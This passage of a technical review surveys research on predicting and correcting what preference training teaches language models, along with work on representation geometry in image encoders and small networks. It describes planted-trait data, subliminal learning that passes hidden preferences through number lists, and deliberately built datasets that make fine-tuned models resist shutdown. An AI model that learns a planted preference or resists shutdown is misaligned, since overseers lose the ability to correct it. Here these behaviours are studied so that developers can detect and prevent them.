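|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 40% | 67% |

Training favours the less helpful response because it has more bold text. Dividing out the bold score reverses the preference. A developer can attempt this in four places:

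- Filtering removes the examples, or only the tokens, in which the concept accounts for the preference.
- Prompting supplies the concept through the training prompt, as inoculation prompting does.
- Steering supplies it through the activations, as preventative steering does.
- Reward shaping subtracts a concept score s, read from a probe or an SAE feature, so that the reward becomes r − λs.

If s is the logarithm of the bold score, λ = 1 gives the last column of the table. With λ = 2, the probabilities become 14 and 86 per cent, so training discourages bold text. Reward shaping can therefore teach the opposite of a lesson in the data, whereas filtering can only remove the lesson. A negative λ strengthens a concept that the developer wants.

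DPO has no separate reward, so the correction goes into its loss:

loss = −log σ(βd + λa)

Here d is how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than it did before training, a is how much the concept favours the chosen response, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(βd + λa). At the start of training d is 0, so this factor is 0.5 for an uncorrected pair and 0.12 for a pair where λa is 2. The second pair changes the model about a quarter as much because the concept already explains most of that preference.

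The formula doesn't guarantee that the four corrections behave alike. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, for instance, preventative steering and inoculation prompting affected the gradient differently. The derivation also assumes that concepts are statistically independent, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Planted goblins and unwanted formatting

To test the corrections on a known problem, the researchers planted five traits in the data, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5 per cent of the example replies and replaced about 5 per cent of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen response showed the trait. They changed the example replies too because DPO mostly amplifies what a model already does, so it would have nothing to amplify in a model that never mentions goblins.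 After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard benchmarks.

Prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. Filtering out tokens was less reliable for traits such as formality, which are spread through a whole reply and so are harder to remove than a single word like "goblin".

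This test was favourable because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and computed its direction from examples written by the same language model that wrote the planted responses. They also built each planted pair so that its responses differed mainly in that trait. The experiment shows that the corrections can work when a developer has a clean direction for the concept. According to Goodfire, predictive data debugging could also find the goblins, but the company doesn't say how high they ranked.

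Reward shaping may be preferable because it needs a direction only to detect a trait, so it can use directions that steer badly. Among the planted traits, the direction for avoiding conflict detected the trait almost perfectly on held-out examples, but adding it to the model scored only 0.20 out of 2 on a steering test modelled on AxBench. Many directions in AxBench itself also steered badly.

Formatting was a harder test because the concepts overlap. DPO on Dolci made Llama use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search rather than a judge model. Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall, usually with little loss on general benchmarks. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers detected the formatting, and every method had strong off-target effects.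 For example, suppressing bold text could also reduce emoji and tables.

The off-target effects seem to come from the detectors. A linear probe trained to find bold text behaved more like a probe for formatting in general. Individual SAE features disturbed the other formats less but also removed less of the intended one, possibly because an SAE splits bold text into several features, perhaps one for each markup language, and a correction that uses only one feature misses the rest. The same splitting made the features useless as labels for rhyme, but here it helped to keep the formats apart.

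A developer wouldn't need activations for this job. The researchers used text search to filter whole examples and to choose which ones got an inoculation prompt. They didn't use it to remove individual tokens or to supply the score in reward shaping, the two methods that did best. A script that counts bold markers could do both of those tasks too, so the experiment can't show that reading the formatting from activations was an advantage over text search.

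### Better refusals, stubborn flattery

The safety experiment matters more, because no script can recognise every harmful request. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, three on Dolci and the largest on a similar dataset. DPO raised the models' general benchmark scores but made them refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so some of the decline in safety may reflect a general shift towards compliance.

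Reward shaping was the only correction that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the benchmark gain, and the researchers could adjust the balance between that gain and better refusals by changing λ. They left inoculation prompting out of the results because it gave no consistent improvement. They also did not compare reward shaping with adding more examples of good refusals, which many developers would try first.

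The researchers first steered the model while it trained on chosen responses, hoping to strengthen refusal. After this training, adding the refusal direction to the model produced less refusal than before, and recomputing the direction recovered only part of the effect. Adding the direction on the rejected responses, where the data were teaching the model not to refuse, worked better. The researchers suspect that the model learns to compensate for steering at a fixed place, while a change to the loss lets training adjust the model in whatever way is easiest.

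The corrections did much less for the four narrow habits. Even the best correction for each habit only partly reduced it, and only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The links remained more common than before DPO, and the model still flattered users about physics. The fan fiction habit still grew after the researchers deleted the relevant examples. They then found a larger set of such stories in the example replies from the previous stage of training. DPO may have strengthened what the model had already learned there, perhaps through other kinds of fan fiction that stayed in the data.

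A broader attempt to reduce sycophancy failed too. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high, and increasing λ further lowered benchmark scores without reducing sycophancy. By contrast, increasing the weight on a playfulness score made the model steadily more playful, though its capability gradually declined. The researchers conclude that reward shaping needs enough examples in the data that differ in the trait, and Dolci had few examples of sycophancy outside physics.

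The researchers trace most of these failures to the method's assumption that concepts are independent entries in a flat list. Flattery about physics, for example, combines a kind of prompt with a kind of response, and it should be possible to suppress it without affecting physics or politeness in general. Bold text is part of markdown formatting, which is part of a broader assistant style. The researchers have left a version that uses these relations for later work, so the part of their programme that depends most on geometry is still untested.

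### Adding the average of the data

A simpler method predicts side effects by turning the dataset into a steering vector. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a model over the examples before training it on them, and averaged the last token's activation at each layer. They then added this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the model starts to show a behaviour, they predict that training on the data will cause it.

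They tried this on data with hidden preferences. In one case, a model told to love pandas had continued lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer pandas, though the lists never mention them. This is known as subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in per cent:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
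| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York is badly wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also made the model answer "New York" less often, down to 0.8 per cent, so something else about the fine-tuning must have caused that drop.

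The choice of α makes these results look better than they are. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and took the best result, which in practice came from the strength that produced the most of the behaviour before the text became incoherent. Because this method looks for the largest increase, it can hardly predict a decline.

Their safety results raise another doubt. Before training, 40.75 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-14B succeeded. For a set of harmless instructions on safety topics, adding twice the average raised this to 47.25 per cent, but subtracting the same amount raised it to 48 per cent. That looks more like general damage than a signal from the data. For a second set, unrelated to safety, adding the average raised the rate to 52.1 per cent and subtracting it made almost no difference, which is better evidence of a signal. The method also predicted that both instruction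 sets would do more harm than two sets of code, but the opposite happened.

The procedure took between a tenth and about a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning. However, a developer has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and nobody looking at lists of numbers would think to ask about pandas. Goodfire's method produces its own list of behaviours to test for.

### Would reading the data do as well?

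The obvious alternative is to give the data to a language model and ask what training on it will do. Goodfire overstates the difference between the two approaches when it argues that a language model has to guess, while its own method measures what will be learned. SAE features measure what is in the data, and concluding that the model being trained will learn it requires a further inference. Goodfire's method also uses a language model to describe its feature groups. The company doesn't report a comparison between the two approaches.

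Wang and colleagues did include one, in which they told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and asked it to rate examples for hidden signals. It found nothing, but GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models read data much better. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a harder and much larger test. They searched for datasets of about 150 examples that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if in the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate to see its effect, and ended up with 6,575 datasets.

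They gave 64 of these to 21 machine-learning researchers and to GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several, so the table also gives the harder score for naming the behaviour that the search had aimed for:

| Reader | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
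| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The harder score is more informative because about 67 per cent of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, so a reader who always predicted more resistance would have beaten the researchers on the easier score. GPT-5.6 Sol often made that prediction too, but it still named the intended behaviour more than four times as often as chance.

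Reading still misses a lot. Across the full collection, three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick the intended behaviour from only eight options for 20 per cent of the datasets. These datasets are harder than most, because much of the search favoured data whose intended behaviour language models struggled to identify. In ordinary data, a reader might do better on each example but have too many examples to read. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from Dolci would contain about one from a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. A developer could have a language model read everything, or first sort the pairs by topic with ordinary text embeddings. Nobody has tested whether SAE features would find more than these methods.

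The collection could settle the question. Ye and colleagues mention that it could be used to test Goodfire's method, but they didn't run the method themselves. Their datasets have one response per prompt instead of a chosen and a rejected one, so the test would need the variant for unpaired data that Goodfire used to find the fan fiction in the example replies.

Their transfer results suggest that activations might help most with the effects that readers miss. They fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset, and 72 per cent of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. The figure was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect all three versions of GPT-5.6 predicted correctly from reading them, but 53 per cent for those that all three got wrong. The effects that readers miss therefore depend more on which model is trained, and that model's activations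 provide information about it that a reader lacks.

A developer could also predict a dataset's effects without using geometry, by fine-tuning a small model on the data and testing it before training the large one. In the same results, 82 per cent of the effects found in the 1.7-billion-parameter model also appeared in one with 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that had affected the small model, so it is unknown how many effects would appear only in the large one. The developer would also have to know what to test for, and a ranked list of feature groups could help them decide where to start.

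## Setting the geometry through the training loss

The methods so far work with the geometry that a model develops on its own. A developer can also choose a geometry before training and add a term to the loss that rewards the model for adopting it. The developer then doesn't have to search the trained model for a concept's direction. But a network may satisfy the extra term without learning anything different, so an experiment has to show that the new geometry affected the result.

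### Measuring the shape of a trained network

Researchers often summarise a set of activations by its effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. They take the variances λ along the main directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) and compute

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3, because the activations spread equally in three directions. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66 ≈ 1.5, and variances of 10, 0 and 0 give 1.

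Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle would have an effective dimension of 2, and seven at equal distances from one another would have an effective dimension of 6. *Context Is King* (2026) reports 4.8 for the weekday averages in a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and 5.0 in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both values are closer to that of seven equidistant points than to that of a circle, which fits what Gupta and colleagues found in Llama. When a prompt arranged the days in a line, the values fell to 1.5 and 2.7, although the researchers read those activations at a different token. The geometry of a concept can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

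Papyan, Han and Donoho described another pattern in 2020, which they named neural collapse. If a classifier keeps training after it gets every training example right, its last-layer activations for each class converge to the class average, and the averages become equally far apart. With ten classes, the effective dimension of these activations approaches 9. The pattern concerns training examples, so a network that has memorised wrong labels could show it too.

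Training also changes how far apart a network places similar inputs. The pullback metric, which earlier measured a step in activation space by its effect on the output, can also measure a small change to the input by its effect on the activations:

G(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Here J contains the rate at which each activation changes with each input coordinate, and the square root of G's determinant measures how much the network enlarges a small region around x. In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that infinitely wide networks with random weights have highly symmetric metrics. Training breaks this symmetry, and classifiers learn to enlarge regions along their decision boundaries. For example, a one-dimensional classifier with the activation tanh(5x) and a boundary at x = 0 makes a small step at the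 boundary five times longer and shrinks the same step at x = 1 to about a thousandth of its length. Enlarging the boundary region helps separate the classes, but it could simply be a result of having learned to separate them.

Even if one of these measures rises and falls with accuracy, changing it may not improve the model. Longer training or stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could affect the geometry and the accuracy separately. The geometry can also change without changing the network's behaviour. For example, an activation might have three uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1. If we multiply the first number by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for it by 10, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the activation's effective dimension falls from 3 to 1.04.

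### A bell curve for image embeddings

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) set the geometry of encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. They train the encoder without labels, by showing it several views of the same image, such as different crops, and pulling the views' embeddings together. An encoder could make these embeddings match perfectly by giving every image the same one, a useless result called collapse. Earlier methods prevent collapse with several tricks, such as a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. LeJEPA replaces them with one penalty, which pushes the distribution of embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

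The argument for this target is that nobody knows in advance what people will use the encoder for. They usually freeze it and fit a linear probe for their own task, with a penalty on large weights. Along a direction with variance s, the probe recovers about

s / (s + p)

of the signal, where p is the size of the penalty. With p = 0.1 and two directions of variance 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95 per cent along the first and 50 per cent along the second. If both have a variance of 1, it recovers 91 per cent along either. Equal variances lose a little on tasks that need the first direction and gain a lot on tasks that need the second, so they are the best protection against the worst case. This argument says nothing about the bell shape. For that, Balestriero and LeCun prove that an isotropic Gaussian minimises the systematic error of two other kinds of predictor, one of which averages the labels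 of nearby embeddings.

It is hard to compare distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions, so their penalty, SIGReg, compares them along random lines. A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projection onto every line is a standard bell curve. For a direction a and a batch of N embeddings z, SIGReg computes

φ(t) = average of e^(i t a·z)

test(a) = N ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

where w gives less weight to large values of t. For a standard bell curve, φ(1) is about 0.61. If the encoder has collapsed and every embedding is zero, φ(1) is 1 and the test shows a large difference. The full loss is

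loss = (1 − λ) × average ‖z − μ‖² + λ × average test(a)

where μ is the average embedding of an image's largest views. Training draws new directions at every step.

The penalty prevents collapse without the tricks. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 networks from eight architecture families on a ten-class set of photographs, and a linear probe on each reached between 91.5 and 95 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed between 71.8 and 75.0 per cent when they changed the number of directions and the details of the integral. The training loss has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, or nearly 0.99 after a correction for λ, so a developer can use it to compare runs without labelled data.

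LeJEPA is less impressive on accuracy. A large encoder trained with it reached 79 per cent on ImageNet, but older methods reach similar accuracy with smaller encoders. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, list 78.2 per cent for DINO and 79.8 per cent for iBOT at one of these smaller sizes. At the same size and with a quarter of the training, LeJEPA reached 72.1 per cent and a successor, VISReg, reached 75.7 per cent. Das and Chaudhari also question LeJEPA's stability, since its accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 points with the choice of λ.

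### Did the Gaussian cause the gain?

Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA doesn't produce the geometry it is designed to produce. They built batches of 256 embeddings that used only 32 of 64 dimensions, then adjusted them to lower their score on SIGReg, LeJEPA's test for isotropy. 90 per cent of these batches passed as isotropic. Using more random directions didn't improve detection, though a batch of 1,024 exposed a milder collapse, to 48 dimensions. In a real training run with 64-dimensional embeddings, the effective dimension was 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200, whereas an isotropic Gaussian would have 64.

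The two halves of LeJEPA's loss also conflict. If the views of an image point in different directions, they lie further apart when their embeddings are long, so the loss from pulling views together is proportional to

Σ ρ²D

where ρ is the length of an image's embeddings and D is how much the directions of its views disagree. Take two images with disagreements of 1 and 4, and two available lengths, 2 and 3. Giving the longer embedding to the first image costs 9 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 25, while giving it to the second costs 4 × 1 + 9 × 4 = 40. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings. Those images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction, and an isotropic Gaussian doesn't allow that.

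Das and Chaudhari therefore split the target into three conditions: the right spread of lengths, directions spread evenly over a sphere, and independence between the two. They trained the same architecture on the 100-class ImageNet with different combinations:

| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 80.0% |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.0% |
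| Lengths and directions, applied with a different optimisation method (PolarReg) | 82.4% |

Enforcing the full Gaussian more strictly gained one point, and dropping one of its conditions gained another. A better way of applying the two remaining conditions gained the most, 1.4 points. These results are evidence that LeJEPA's success does not come from the exact Gaussian. An encoder needs some protection from collapse, but several distributions seem to provide it. Other successors to LeJEPA aim for an even spread over a sphere, or for distributions that stay close to a low-dimensional part of the space. Das and Chaudhari also object that the original argument for the Gaussian is based on the worst possible task, whereas real tasks have structure that unequal variances can suit.

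VICReg, a 2022 method, is a simpler regulariser that gives the embeddings equal variances and no correlations. LeJEPA becomes VICReg if SIGReg's test uses enough directions and checks only the mean and variance of each projection. Balestriero and LeCun advise against this version because many degenerate shapes also pass the test. VICReg would be the right control for testing whether the bell shape matters, but Das and Chaudhari's main comparison on ImageNet doesn't include it.

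Setting the geometry did allow one useful prediction. PolarReg fixes the distribution of embedding lengths in advance, so a developer can choose a cut-off for suspiciously short embeddings before training. Length then distinguished ordinary photographs from galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. Length also indicated confidence, as a probe was 76.7 per cent accurate on all the ImageNet test images but 91.8 per cent on the 10 per cent with the longest embeddings.

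None of these penalties specifies which properties of an image the encoder should learn. That depends in large part on the training views. For example, the length test misses mild blur and changes of contrast because the views varied in those ways and the encoder learned to ignore them. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 53.1 to 75.1 per cent depending on the number of views, and changing the details of the penalty had a much smaller effect.

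### Making a small network generalise sooner

LeJEPA's penalty spreads embeddings over more dimensions. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) also reports a benefit, but from squeezing activations into fewer dimensions. The aim was to shorten the delay in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

The networks learned three small tasks. Two were addition and division with remainders modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The third was combining two rearrangements of five objects. Each network trained on 30 per cent of the possible questions and took its test on the rest. After an initial period, usually 1,000 or 2,000 steps, Kazanskii gradually introduced a penalty on each hidden layer:

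penalty = sum of all variances after the d largest

With variances of 8, 1 and 1 and d = 1, the penalty is 2. The table gives the average number of training steps, in thousands, before a network generalised, using the best settings found for each task:

| Task | Simple network, ordinary | Simple network, penalty | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 362.1 | 6.9 | 66.4 | 33.0 |
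| Division | 330.9 | 8.4 | 89.4 | 48.7 |
| Rearrangements | 300.2 | 12.8 | 72.6 | 48.9 |

The main result, a 52-fold speed-up on addition, shrinks to about fourfold against a better baseline. The ordinary network used a weight decay of 0.1, and raising this one standard setting to 1.0 cut the average from 362,000 steps to 27,000, a 13-fold speed-up. With the penalty, the average was about 7,000. Kazanskii ran this comparison only for addition in the simple network. The strength of the penalty also matters a lot on the hardest task. With a weaker penalty, the rearrangement networks took about 180,000 to 220,000 steps on average, and up to three in ten failed to generalise within the limit of 500,000.

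Some evidence links generalisation to dimension. In every run analysed, the effective dimension of the last hidden layer fell below half its starting value before the network generalised, and the penalty brought both events forward. But in the ordinary addition networks, generalisation came some 264,000 steps after the fall, which took about 19,000 steps, so a lower dimension was not enough by itself. In a network with 128 numbers per activation, values of d from 2 to 64 all gave average generalisation times below 18,000 steps, so the exact target hardly mattered.

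The penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their dimension. For example, halving every activation reduces variances of 8, 1 and 1 to 2, 0.25 and 0.25, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 0.5 but leaves the effective dimension at 1.5. The networks' normalisation layers may limit this shrinking. Testing a plain penalty on activation size would have shown how much the choice of directions added, but Kazanskii didn't do this.

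The method also failed in wider transformers. With 32 numbers per activation, the penalty roughly halved the time to generalise on addition. With 64, only two of five runs generalised within 200,000 steps, and with 128 only one did, although all the runs without the penalty succeeded. Kazanskii had kept d at 4 while the networks grew, so a larger value might have worked better, but a developer would still have to find it by trial and error.

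Where the penalty works, it controls when the network generalises. The training questions and answers already determine what it should learn, and a successful run gives the same correct sums with or without the penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a developer could choose between two behaviours that fit the training data equally well.

### Reserving a direction for red

In concept anchoring, the developer picks a direction before training and uses the loss to place a concept there. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* first tried this on colours, with a small autoencoder that encodes a colour's red, green and blue values as four numbers and then reconstructs the original values. The loss drew red towards a fixed point and vivid colours towards a plane. The hues formed a colour wheel around red, even though the labels were noisy and no other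 hue had an assigned position.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, went on to remove the anchored concept. They scale every embedding z to length 1 and use this loss:

loss = rebuilding error + α × average (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + β × (1 − z·v)

The middle term pushes apart nearly identical embeddings. Because of its high exponent, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The last term pulls only the examples labelled red towards the chosen direction v.

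The method needed few labels, about 83 among 96,064 training examples. But those examples were drawn repeatedly from only 512 colours, so the network saw each colour nearly 200 times on average. The small share of labels is therefore weak evidence about how many a developer would need for varied text.

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the red component from the embedding while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of that dimension to zero. The table shows how much the rebuilding error rose in the networks they selected:

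| Colour | Suppression, red anchored | Ablation, red anchored | Suppression, red isolated | Ablation, red isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablation damaged cyan in the first design because cyan, red's opposite, lay at the other end of the same dimension. Suppression did not affect cyan because it acts only on embeddings that point towards red. For the second design, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push every colour away from red's dimension early in training, then let the anchor pull red back to it. Ablation then removed red without harming cyan. They also gave this network an extra embedding dimension and different hidden layers, so the new terms may not be the only reason for the improvement.

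The geometry predicted the size of the effect well. If suppression leaves the network to guess a middle grey, the error for pure red should be

((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 3 = 0.25

and if ablation produces a random colour, it should be 0.33 on average. The measured values were 0.28 in the first design and 0.34 in the second. In the first design, similarity to red also predicted how much suppression harmed each colour, with an average R² of 0.95 across 60 training runs. For ablation in the second design, the average was 0.86 and varied much more between runs. The table shows the best network of each kind, so a developer who trains only one should expect less.

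This also worked with a larger subspace. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two dimensions, and after they deleted both, the network could no longer reproduce hue but still rebuilt black, grey and white correctly.

Several earlier versions failed. Fraser and Wielopolski first trained on six colours and introduced the others later, expecting a clean colour wheel to form early. The colours ended up out of order in about a quarter of those runs, and training on all the colours from the start worked better. They also found no fixed strengths for the loss terms that worked, so they varied the strengths during training and tuned the schedules by watching the embeddings move. Tuning this way is practical for a network that trains for 1,500 steps, but would be very expensive for a language model.

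It is less clear that anchoring works better than finding the direction after training. Fraser and Wielopolski don't report the obvious control, which is to train an ordinary autoencoder and then remove red using a difference of means. That might work well for suppression, because colours have a simple geometry even before training. The case for anchoring is stronger for permanent removal, because the concept then needs its own dimension and ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

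Fraser and Wielopolski leave transformers to later work and suggest starting with models the size of GPT-2. Cloud and colleagues have already done something similar in a language model, where they masked gradients to put "California" in an assigned place. Their result suggests that a language model can keep a concept where a developer assigns it, and that the developer may not need a geometric penalty to put it there.

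Anchoring determines where a network stores a concept, but the network still learns it. To control behaviour, the developer has to remove the concept afterwards, and that works only if the network has no other copy. The colour network has to pass everything through four or five numbers, so it has little room for a second copy. A transformer has far more room, and Fraser and Wielopolski warn that it might bypass the anchor through its residual stream.
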